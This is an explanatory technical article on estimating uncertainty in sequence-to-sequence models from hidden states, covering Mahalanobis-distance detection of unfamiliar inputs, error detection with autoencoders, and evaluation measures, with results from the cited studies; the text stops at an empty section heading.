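# Estimating the uncertainty of sequence-to-sequence models from their hidden states

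## What does it mean to estimate uncertainty from hidden states?

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that maps an input sequence to an output sequence, such as an English sentence to a French one, a recording to a transcript, or last week's electricity demand to tomorrow's. The output looks equally finished whether it is right or wrong, so users need a separate estimate of how far to trust it, called the predictive uncertainty. Most established methods treat the network's weights, the numbers that training sets, as uncertain and run many versions of the network to get this estimate. Other methods, which need less computation, keep one set of weights and estimate uncertainty from the network's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer and position between input and output.

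### One input, from encoder to output

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, illustrated their model with an input "ABC" and an output "WXYZ". The first half of the model, the encoder, takes in one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and combines it with the hidden state from the previous step. In the simplest recurrent network the update is

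$$h_t = \mathrm{sigm}(W^{hx}x_t + W^{hh}h_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, the matrices $W$ hold learned weights, and sigm squeezes every entry into the range from 0 to 1. Sutskever and colleagues used a more elaborate unit, the LSTM, which retains information over longer stretches. They also fed the input in backwards, because training went better that way. Once the encoder has processed the end-of-sentence marker, its last hidden state stands for the whole input. In their system that state consisted of 8,000 numbers.

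The second half, the decoder, starts from this vector and computes hidden states of its own. A linear layer turns each decoder state into one score per vocabulary word, 80,000 of them here. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which gives a probability for every word. Suppose the decoder picks W. It takes W as its next input, updates its hidden state and computes a fresh distribution for the second position, and so on until it produces the end marker. The probability of the whole output $y$ given the input $x$ and weights $w$ is the product of the steps:

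$$p(y \mid x, w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, w).$$

The sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities. If the four letters and the end marker had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, it would be about 0.32. Longer outputs tend to score lower because their probability is a product of more factors. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the exponential of the negative average log probability per token, which gives about 1.26 in this example.

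Most current systems use the Transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. It replaces the recurrent steps with attention, a weighted average over vectors at other positions. The original encoder has six layers, each of which computes a 512-number vector for every input position. The decoder attends to the top layer's vectors instead of receiving a single summary. The last step is the same linear layer and softmax. One input therefore produces a hidden state for every layer and position, so a method that needs a single hidden state has to pick one or average over several.

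Large language models usually have no separate encoder. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) calls them decoder-only. A single stack of layers processes the input and then continues it, so the states at the input positions take the place of the encoder's states. The model still computes the softmax from the hidden state in the same way, and uncertainty methods transfer with little change. The toolkit *LM-Polygraph* (2023), for instance, supports both designs. Forecasting models differ only in the output step, where the decoder state typically determines the centre and width of a distribution over real numbers.

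### Noise in the data and gaps in the training

Uncertainty about an output can have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a sentence can have several good translations, and a household switches its kettle on at no fixed time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. It is high when a translation system trained on English is given French, or when an electricity demand model trained before 2020 is run during the pandemic lockdowns.

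Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its inputs. For example, a demand model without temperature data has to treat the effect of a heatwave as noise, but it could learn much of that effect if it were given temperature readings.

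### The usual recipe: average over the weights

Many different settings of the weights would fit the same training data about equally well. Bayesian statistics expresses this with a weight posterior $p(w \mid D)$, a probability distribution over the weights given the training data $D$. The prediction is then an average over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

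The entropy $H$ of this average, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, gives the total uncertainty. To isolate the epistemic part, one subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks, which leaves the mutual information between output and weights:

$$I(y; w \mid x, D) = H[p(y \mid x, D)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big].$$

For example, if two networks both give each of two possible outputs a probability of 50%, their average is 50/50, with an entropy of one bit. Each network's own entropy is also one bit, so the mutual information is zero, because the networks' predictions don't differ. If instead one network gives the first output 100% and the other gives the second output 100%, the average is still 50/50, but each network's own entropy is zero. The mutual information is then one bit, because all of the uncertainty comes from the difference between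 the networks' predictions.

Nobody can compute the integral for a network of realistic size, so practitioners approximate it with a handful of sampled weight settings:

- **Bayesian neural networks** replace each weight with a distribution, commonly a Gaussian with its own mean and width, and draw weights from it at prediction time. This doubles the number of parameters.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. Leaving it on at prediction time makes every run slightly different, and the spread of the runs stands in for the posterior.
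- **Deep ensembles** consist of several networks, often five, that engineers train separately from different random starting points.

Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the strongest of these on most benchmarks. This is probably because separate training runs end in different regions of weight space, while dropout and the common Bayesian approximations stay close to a single solution and so understate epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much compute to train and run. Whatever the source of the networks, the mutual information can stay low even when they give vague but different distributions.

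The entropies above are sums over every possible output, and a model that produces long sequences has far more possible outputs than an image classifier. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, point out that a vocabulary of $K$ tokens allows $K^L$ outputs of length $L$, each of which would need its own pass through the model. With 80,000 words and an output of twenty words, that is roughly $10^{98}$ passes. They instead use only the few outputs that the system already finds through beam search, which extends the most probable partial outputs and drops the rest.

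Averaging the token-level mutual information along those outputs requires no model runs beyond normal use of the ensemble, but the result does not converge to the true value however many outputs one includes. Malinin and Gales therefore proposed reverse mutual information, a related measure of disagreement whose estimate does converge. They could average the networks' probabilities token by token or over whole sequences. Only whole-sequence averaging matches the formula, but token-by-token averaging gave slightly better translations.

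### The alternative: fix the weights and use the states

Hidden-state methods drop the weight posterior. The weights stay at the one setting that training produced, and the estimate is either a score $s(h)$ computed from the hidden state $h$, or a distribution $q(h \mid x)$ over hidden states that the decoder turns into a distribution over outputs:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \int p(y \mid h, w)\, q(h \mid x)\, dh.$$

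This formula integrates over the hidden state, a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, whereas the Bayesian formula integrates over the weights, of which there may be billions. The clearest example is the forecasting system in *DiffLoad* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2023), which concentrates the model's uncertainty in the hidden state instead of making the parameters random.

Methods for estimating uncertainty from hidden states fall into three families. Distance methods record the hidden states of the training data and measure how far a new input's state lies from them. Sampling methods generate several hidden states for the same input and measure how much the outputs vary. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), for example, generates these states by randomly mixing those that different upper layers computed for the same token. Probes are small models trained on past examples to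 predict from the hidden state whether the output is correct.

The choice of hidden state also determines when the estimate is available. Encoder states are available before the decoder produces its first word, while methods that score a finished output must wait until generation ends. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this delay as a limitation of single-generation methods in general.

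None of this follows from the Bayesian formula. A single network does not directly show what other networks trained on the same data would have produced. Its hidden states may contain indirect signs of what they would have produced, but only experiments can establish whether they do.

### How to judge an uncertainty estimate

Researchers use several measures, and they answer different questions.

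**AUROC** is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank negatives above positives. In error detection, a positive case is a wrong output. In out-of-distribution detection, it is an input from a different source than the training data, and a score that does well at one of these tasks can do badly at the other.

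**The prediction rejection ratio** does not require sorting outputs into right and wrong, which suits translation and summarisation. One discards outputs in order, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the average quality of the rest. The ratio divides the gain over random discarding by the gain an ideal ranking would achieve, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance and negative values are worse.

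**Calibration** means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result depends on how the predictions are grouped.

**Coverage**, the equivalent for interval forecasts, is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. For 90% intervals, it should be 90%. Very wide intervals easily reach high coverage, so it needs to be read together with their width.

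**The continuous ranked probability score** rewards forecasts that are both accurate and narrow. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, and the value turns out to be $y$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2 dz,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}$ is 0 below the true value and 1 from there on. Lower is better. For a forecast that names a single number, the score equals the absolute error.

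AUROC and the rejection ratio depend only on the order of the scores, so a score can rank well without being calibrated. Suppose a model gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. Its AUROC is 1, but if half the answers are wrong, its confidences are badly calibrated, averaging 0.985 when its accuracy is 0.5.

The difference can matter in practice. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a system that answers a multiple-choice question only when its confidence passes a threshold chosen to limit errors. The system answered 84.9% of the questions using scores based on sequence probability, but only 5.0% using a linear probe. The paper attributes the low figure to poor calibration of the probe's confidences. The test covered one small model and one question set, and poor calibration can often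 be repaired. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) fits a monotonic curve from raw score to observed quality on held-out examples, which makes the scores interpretable and preserves their order.

### The baseline to beat

A model computes sequence probability as it generates the output. Using this probability to estimate uncertainty requires no training data, extra run or access to the inner layers, so a hidden-state method is worth using only if it adds information that sequence probability lacks.

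There is also a theoretical case for using the probability of a single output. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) starts from a general formula that splits the expected error of a prediction into an aleatoric and an epistemic term. If error is measured by log probability, the aleatoric term is the entropy over all outputs, which is an intractable sum. If error depends only on whether an output is the most probable one, the term is one minus the probability of the most probable output. Choosing the most probable token at each step usually comes close to finding that output. The paper leaves out the epistemic term, which would still require a posterior over billions of weights.

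They then compared this single number with five measures that each need ten sampled outputs, using six language models on three question-answering sets. Sequence probability had an average AUROC of 0.721, against 0.707 for the best of the others, and came out ahead in 13 of 18 settings. The margin is small, and the comparison did not include hidden-state methods. Still, beating only the sampling measures is weak evidence that a new method is useful. Sequence probability also leaves plenty of room for improvement, especially on full-sentence answers, where its AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.65.

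Vashurin and colleagues found the same dependence on length. Across their question-answering, translation and summarisation tasks, the rejection ratio of sequence probability fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for outputs of more than 210. This is partly because a long answer can be phrased in many ways, and the probability is split among them. A correct answer may therefore score low merely because it has many equivalents.

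A more serious failure occurs on unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales gave French and German sentences to an ensemble of ten English-to-German translation models. The models often copied the input to the output with high confidence. The length-adjusted sequence probability under the averaged ensemble detected the foreign sentences with an AUROC of 0.19 for French and 0.29 for German, far worse than guessing. Reverse mutual information, which measures how much the ten models disagree, reached 0.71 and 0.76 on the same outputs, and 0.80 and 0.89 with five outputs per sentence. A single network has no such disagreement to measure, so detecting the French sentences would have to rely on something other than its output probabilities.

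## Can distance in hidden space reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A translation model trained on English also computes hidden states for a French sentence, but those states may lie in a region where training sentences rarely fall. Distance methods detect such states with one run of one network and need no examples of unfamiliar inputs. They require access to the hidden states and to a sample of the training data, which outside users of commercial models usually lack.

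### Measuring the distance

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, set out the procedure for models that generate text:

1. Run the trained model on a sample of its training inputs. For each input, average the encoder's final-layer states over all positions, which gives one vector $z$.
2. Fit a Gaussian to these vectors by computing their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction.
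3. Compute $z$ for the new input in the same way and take its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

The output version instead averages the decoder's final-layer states over the output tokens. Ren and colleagues fit its Gaussian to the reference outputs in the training data, such as human-written summaries, and measure how far the model's own output lies from them.

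Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction. Suppose the hidden states have two uncorrelated dimensions with mean 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) scores $3^2/4 = 2.25$. The point (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it scores $1.5^2/0.25 = 9$ because training examples rarely fall that far from the mean in the second direction.

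The score's average over the training examples equals the number of dimensions, which is 2 here and 512 in the translation model that Ren and colleagues used, so a raw score means little by itself. In practice, one picks a threshold, such as the score that 95% of held-out familiar inputs fall below. Half the score plus a constant is the negative log density of the fitted Gaussian, so a high score means that the input would be improbable if the training states followed a Gaussian. The same quadratic form appears in the predictive variance of Bayesian linear regression.

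### Subtracting a background

An input can be far from the training mean merely because it differs in ways in which all text differs. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with a second Gaussian, fitted to broad background text:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z).$$

For their background data, Ren and colleagues used C4, a large collection of English web pages, for summarisation and ParaCrawl, a web crawl of English–French sentence pairs, for translation. Suppose the background in the two-dimensional example also has mean 0 but a variance of 4 in both directions. The point (3, 0) then has a background distance of 2.25 and a relative score of 0. General text varies as much in that direction as the training data do, so the deviation doesn't indicate that the input is unusual for this model. The point (0, 1.5) has a background distance of only about 0.56 and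 a relative score of about 8.4.

Ren and colleagues interpret a negative relative score as a sign that the input is close to the training domain, and a positive score as a sign that it is not. This is only a rough guide, because the formula omits a constant that depends on the widths of the two Gaussians. In the example, the point with a relative score of 0 is four times as probable under the training Gaussian as under the background one. Omitting the constant does not affect the ranking of inputs or the AUROC.

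The output version fits the background Gaussian to the model's own outputs on background text, so it needs no reference outputs for that text. The background then also includes the errors the model makes on unfamiliar inputs, which increases the contrast with the references.

### A summariser trained on BBC news

Ren and colleagues tested these scores on PEGASUS, a summarisation Transformer fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles with very short summaries. They mixed BBC test articles with texts from other sources. The table gives the AUROC for detecting those texts.

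| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Perplexity over ten dropout runs | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.956 |
| Input distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

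Almost any score can separate chats from news articles. News from other publishers is harder to detect, and perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summariser often produced the sentence "All images are copyrighted" for CNN articles, and a stock phrase like this probably has low perplexity. But it looks nothing like a BBC summary, which may be why the output distance did so much better than the input distance here.

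Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to separate the hidden states of training text from those of background text. It detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles even better, with an AUROC of 0.997 from input states and 0.989 from output states. But its scores for other news and Reddit stories largely overlapped, while the relative distance placed other news between BBC articles and the more distant sources. That ordering is useful if the system should handle slightly unfamiliar inputs and refuse only very unfamiliar ones.

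The second experiment used an English-to-French Transformer. The input's relative distance detected passages from the Koran, IT texts and film subtitles with AUROCs of 0.957, 0.959 and 0.969, respectively. The corresponding AUROCs for perplexity were 0.657, 0.343 and 0.359.

Legal text was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.389 for the relative distance of the input and 0.355 for that of the output, so these scores tended to rank legal sentences as more familiar than held-out sentences from the training source. Ren and colleagues point to word overlap as an explanation, since 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal set also occurred in the training data, the highest share of any test set. The model also translated the legal sentences better than the held-out ones. The low AUROC may therefore result from the experiment labelling every text from another dataset "out-of-distribution", rather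 than from a flaw in the score.

The choice of background data also matters. When Ren and colleagues replaced ParaCrawl with single sentences from C4, the output AUROC for legal text fell further, to 0.259, while the results for the other test sets changed by less than 0.05.

### Comparison with ensembles

In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) compared distance with the methods that use several networks. They trained ensembles of five mBART models to translate English into German and Russian, and ensembles of five BART models to summarise news, emails, film reviews and debates. For question answering, they ran a ready-made T5 model several times with dropout instead of training separate networks. The unfamiliar inputs came from other domains or languages, or were familiar inputs with their words shuffled.

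They also tested robust density estimation, which changes the distance method in two ways. It first reduces the hidden states to the few directions in which they vary most. It then estimates the covariance from the most tightly grouped subset of the training examples, so that a few outliers cannot inflate it.

The table shows some of the AUROCs from the paper's appendix. The ensemble column gives the lowest and highest of fourteen ensemble scores, and both distance columns use encoder states.

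| Training data → unfamiliar input | Length-adjusted sequence probability | Ensemble scores | Distance | Robust variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German → French | 0.37 | 0.17–0.86 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| English–German → Reddit | 0.67 | 0.43–0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| English–Russian → French | 0.87 | 0.45–0.88 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| English–Russian → Reddit | 0.79 | 0.37–0.81 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Film reviews → BBC news | 0.23 | 0.10–0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
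| BBC news → film reviews | 0.76 | 0.62–0.91 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| English questions → Russian | 0.41 | 0.02–0.82 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The first row resembles a test in which Malinin and Gales found that a German translation model copied French sentences with high confidence. The mBART model did the same. It returned the sentence "Son côté humain est ressorti" unchanged, with a probability-based uncertainty of 0.05 and a distance-based uncertainty of 0.97, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many ensemble scores fell below 0.5 on French because the five networks all copied the input and so did not disagree. On Russian questions, one ensemble score fell to 0.02. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that the model, trained mostly on English, produced frequent tokens regardless of the question.

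Distance scored lower than sequence probability on three of the four English–Russian tests: French (0.74 against 0.87), Reddit, and audiobook transcripts (0.86 against 0.97). The gap on French is substantial, although the paper describes distance's performance on French and Reddit as slightly lower. One possible reason is that a model that writes Cyrillic is less likely to copy French, so its output probabilities remain informative. The Russian training set was also about ten times as large as the German one, and more varied data may produce a wider Gaussian, so that fewer inputs fall outside it.

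The robust variant did worst on the summariser trained on BBC news, where its AUROC on the three other kinds of text ranged from 0.58 to 0.80, below that of sequence probability. This may be because the variant discards the directions in which the training data vary least. In the two-dimensional example, keeping only the wider direction would reduce the score of (0, 1.5) from 9 to 0.

Smaller choices also matter, such as which hidden states to use and how to combine them. Averaging the last layer's states over all tokens gave the most stable results. When Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the English–Russian model on audiobook transcripts, this average gave an AUROC of 0.86, while averaging over all layers and then taking the maximum over tokens gave only 0.13. Encoder states usually did better than decoder states, but decoder states did better for the BBC summariser on film reviews, reaching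 0.95. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that output states can be more useful in summarisation.

### Is one Gaussian enough?

A Gaussian has a single peak, but Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) object in *RAINPROOF* that the hidden states of a text generator form several clusters, so the fitted mean can fall in a gap between them. Suppose half of the training states lie near −2 on a line and the other half near 2. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance of about 4. A new state at 0, where there are no training states, gets the best possible score of 0, while a typical training state scores 1.

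Darrin and colleagues support their claim about clusters with two plots that project encoder states onto two dimensions. The plots show separate clumps, but not how much these harm detection. In the paper's benchmark, the single Gaussian reached average AUROCs of 0.92 on unfamiliar languages, 0.84 on unfamiliar kinds of dialogue and 0.78 on unfamiliar subject areas. A score computed from the model's output probabilities, without reference data, reached 0.95, 0.79 and 0.85 on the same three categories. The single Gaussian therefore works fairly well despite the clusters, and the comparison doesn't establish whether they limit its performance.

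An obvious remedy is to fit several Gaussians. For classifiers, there can be one for each class, and *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes several methods that do this. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a system that screens prompts to language models, fits one mean to safe prompts and one to unsafe prompts, with a shared covariance, and uses the smaller of the two distances. Translation and summarisation have no such classes, so one would first have to find the clusters and decide how many there are. None of the generation experiments described above tested this.

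Nearest-neighbour methods avoid the assumption by measuring the distance to the $k$-th closest training example, but the results conflict. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, Ren and colleagues found that this raised the AUROC of the input states from 0.651 to 0.887 but lowered that of the output states from 0.944 to 0.860. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison in *AP-OOD* and found the reverse, with AUROC falling from 0.69 to 0.54 for input states and rising from 0.63 to 0.74 for output states. Ren and colleagues took $k = 1000$ from earlier work without tuning it, and a neighbourhood that large may smooth over the clusters that the method is supposed to capture.

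The relative distance still uses single Gaussians, but if background text forms similar clusters, the errors of the two fits may partly cancel. This could explain some of its advantage on news from other publishers, though the advantage could equally come from discounting directions in which all text varies, as in the worked example.

Hofmann and colleagues trace the problem to averaging the token states, before any distance is measured. Suppose each familiar input has one token state near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar input has one near (−1, 1) and another near (1, −1). Both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them, whatever shape is fitted to the averages. Their method replaces the plain average with several learned weighted averages, each emphasising different tokens, and adds up the distances computed from each. Training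 requires only familiar examples.

This raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.69 to 0.97 for input states and from 0.63 to 0.94 for output states. With a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, the plain input distance also accepted 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, while the new method accepted 13%. The gain was smaller in translation, where the average AUROC for output states rose from 0.71 to 0.77, compared with 0.72 for perplexity.

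*VLA-FAIL* (2026) supports the point about averaging. It detects failures in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and finds that computing a distance for each token position and taking the largest works better than averaging.

The plain distance did much worse in these experiments than in the original ones. Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.944 for the output distance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, while Hofmann and colleagues obtained 0.63 with the same kind of summariser and the same datasets. One possible cause is that Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to human-written summaries, whereas Hofmann and colleagues appear to have used the model's own. The baselines varied at least as much. On IT texts, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.34 with the first group's translation model, which was trained for two million steps, and 0.91 with the second group's,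 which was trained for 100,000. A ranking of methods on one trained model may therefore not hold for another, even with the same architecture and data.

### Tests on newer language models

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested models with up to 611 million parameters, each with a fairly well-defined training set. It is harder to say what counts as unfamiliar to a large language model. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers often keep the training data secret, that the data are so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them, and that training has several phases with different data. They applied their method to a language model with 160 million parameters and left larger ones to future work.

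Darrin and colleagues made an early attempt with BLOOMZ, a multilingual model whose developers had not deliberately included German. The Mahalanobis distance separated German sentences from those in known languages with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.59 for the best simple probability score. With models specialised in one language pair, the distance did far better on unfamiliar languages, averaging an AUROC of 0.92.

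*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) applies the plain, relative and robust distances to the decoder states of current language models, with a separate Gaussian for each task. "Familiar" therefore means similar to the examples of that task. The paper treats the scores as measures of familiarity, not of confidence in the response.

Saghir (2026) found in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* that distance can also rank inputs the wrong way round. The study used Qwen3-0.6B and four other models with up to four billion parameters. It summarised how the hidden states change from layer to layer in nine numbers, then computed a Mahalanobis distance from those numbers rather than from the hidden states themselves. With harmless messages as the familiar class, the distance detected hate speech with an AUROC of 0.444. A linear classifier trained on labelled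 examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers, so they did contain useful information.

The explanation is geometric. For any group of inputs with mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average squared distance from the training mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MD}] = (\nu-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\nu-\mu) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1} C),$$

where the first term measures how far the group's centre has moved and the second how widely the group spreads. In the two-dimensional example, training points score 2 on average. A group of unfamiliar inputs centred on (2, 0), with a quarter of the training variance in each direction, scores $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. It therefore looks more familiar than the training data, even though its centre has moved. Saghir found this pattern in the hate speech data: the centre was farther away, but the group was tighter. When the study artificially widened the group to match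 the familiar one, the AUROC rose to 0.545.

With ordinary tweets as the familiar class and ironic tweets as the unfamiliar one, both the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to ten nearest neighbours ranked the classes backwards, so using nearest neighbours did not solve the problem. The tests with irony and hate speech are demanding because both are more familiar to a language model than French is to a model trained on English. The Mahalanobis distance did rank spam and attempts to bypass safety rules in the right order.

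Saghir also checked whether detectors were just responding to text length. One detector based on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, which fell to 0.530 when the study compared only messages of similar length. The Mahalanobis distance passed the same check, with an AUROC of 0.828 before and 0.848 after. Length may still have inflated some older results. In the summarisation experiments of Vazhentsev and colleagues, emails averaged 166 tokens and film reviews 973, so a detector could separate them by length without recognising unfamiliar content.

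## Does an unfamiliar hidden state predict a wrong output?

A distance score measures how unusual an input is for the model, but users usually want to know whether the output is wrong. A model can translate an unusual input well. Ren and colleagues tested legal sentences from outside the training source, and the translations scored 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.674 for held-out sentences from the training source. A model can also fail on a familiar input, for instance by choosing the wrong meaning of a common word such as "bank". How well distance predicts errors therefore depends on what causes them.

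### Finding mistranslated sentences

Niehues and Pham (2019), in *Modeling Confidence in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, tested this on a Transformer that translates TED talks between German and English. For their first measure, they ran the encoder over the training data, stored its top-layer states, and computed the Euclidean distance from each token state in a new sentence to its nearest neighbour among the stored states. They scored each sentence by its least familiar token.

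Storing a state for every training token takes a lot of memory even for a small collection of talks, so they replaced the store with an autoencoder. This is a small network that compresses a 512-number state into 256 numbers and then tries to restore the original. It learns to restore the kinds of state that are common in the training data, so a large reconstruction error

$$s_i = \lVert h_i - A(h_i) \rVert$$

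suggests that the state $h_i$ is unusual. Here $A(h_i)$ is the restored state. Neither method needs examples of translation errors.

The reconstruction error gives every dimension equal weight, including those that hardly affect the choice of word. It also ignores the fact that some words are hard to predict even in familiar text. Niehues and Pham therefore fed the restored decoder state into the model's own output layer and recomputed the probability of the word $y_i$ that the model had chosen:

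$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W A(h_i))[y_i].$$

The word's probability usually drops if the restored state differs from the original in a way that matters for that word, and it stays low if the state was familiar but the word was uncertain from the start. This single number therefore reflects both how unfamiliar the state is and how uncertain the model was about the word.

The test used annotations of mistranslated words collected for 1,177 sentences, about 470 of which (39.93%) contained at least one error. Each method selected the 20% of sentences it ranked worst, about 235. A perfect ranking would find half of the faulty sentences this way, compared with 20% for a random ranking.

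| Method | Share of faulty sentences found | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 33.19% | 156 |
| Nearest encoder state | 32.77% | 154 |
| Encoder reconstruction error | 29.57% | 139 |
| Decoder reconstruction error | 31.91% | 150 |
| Probability from the restored decoder state | 34.04% | 160 |

All five did better than chance, but the combination found only four more faulty sentences than plain word probability, a difference too small to mean much. In the worst-ranked 10%, word probability found three more than the combination. The autoencoder also had a slight advantage, because 256 was the best of three sizes that Niehues and Pham tried on these same sentences.

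### Source words and speech

Distance helped more in locating source words that the model had mistranslated. Flagging these words helps people who don't know the target language, since they can rephrase the input. The model assigns output probabilities to target words, so Niehues and Pham used a standard word-alignment tool to transfer them to the source. The worst-ranked 20% of source words then contained 39.86% of the mistranslated ones. When source words were ranked by the encoder reconstruction error, which needs no alignment, the worst 20% contained 49.58%.

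Avoiding alignment errors does not fully explain this gain. The decoder reconstruction error, transferred with the same tool, found 49.51%. With an alignment learned from the hidden states instead of the tool, probability improved to 46.34% and decoder reconstruction error to 53.27%. One possible reason for the remaining gap is that many mistranslated words are rare, so the model was trained on few examples of them.

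In speech recognition, the gain was larger for the stronger model. For a 24-layer recogniser, the worst-ranked 20% of words contained 55.30% of the errors when ranked by probability alone and 60.77% when ranked by the combination. For a 4-layer recogniser, the figures were 43.63% and 43.87%. Perhaps a weak model also makes many mistakes on familiar speech, while a strong model's remaining mistakes are concentrated in unusual passages.

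The speech experiment also suggests that a model's probabilities are worse at detecting its own errors than those of another model. The 24-layer model's probabilities found 57.54% of the errors in the 12-layer model's transcripts, but only 55.30% of those in its own, although its own transcripts were more accurate. This is probably because a model tends to assign high probability to the mistakes it makes. With restored states, the two rates were nearly equal, at 60.97% and 60.77%.

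### Human ratings of summaries

Ren and colleagues studied selective generation, in which a system shows an output only when its predicted quality is high enough. They had crowd workers rate summaries from the summariser trained on BBC news, 100 for each of four sources, on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared each score with the ratings using Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of pairs of summaries that the score and the ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relationship.

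| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input relative distance | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output relative distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output distance, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity and both distances, regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

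On BBC articles, perplexity was somewhat informative and distance was almost useless. On the mixture of all four sources, output distance did better than perplexity, and combining the two did better still. Ren and colleagues combined the scores in two simple ways, by adding each summary's percentile ranks on them and by training a linear regression on a tenth of the data to predict word overlap with a reference summary.

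Input distance had a correlation of 0.336 with quality on the mixture (last column), even though the correlation was close to zero within three of the four sources. This is because average ratings fell from about 3.5 for BBC articles to 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit and 1.9 for chats. A score that only separates the sources will therefore correlate with quality across the mixture, but it won't help to choose between two summaries from the same source. Output distance was somewhat useful within the unfamiliar sources, though each of these correlations is based on only 100 summaries.

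The order in which the system discards outputs by combined score also shows this. It discards Reddit and chat summaries first, and almost no BBC or CNN summaries until it has discarded 30% of the total. In the CNN and Daily Mail set, one of the three summaries with the worst combined scores was the stock phrase about copyrighted images, which the raters gave 1 out of 5.

A separate model that checks whether the summary follows from the article achieved a correlation of 0.381 on the mixture, lower than the combined scores. On BBC articles, the familiar inputs, its correlation was 0.337, higher than that of any score Ren and colleagues derived from distance or perplexity.

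Distance contributed less in translation. Within each of ten test sets, BLEURT's correlation with perplexity was between 0.222 and 0.389, while its correlation with the input's relative distance was between −0.071 and 0.197. On the mixture, adding distance to perplexity still raised the correlation from 0.286 to 0.361.

### Why the two signals complement each other

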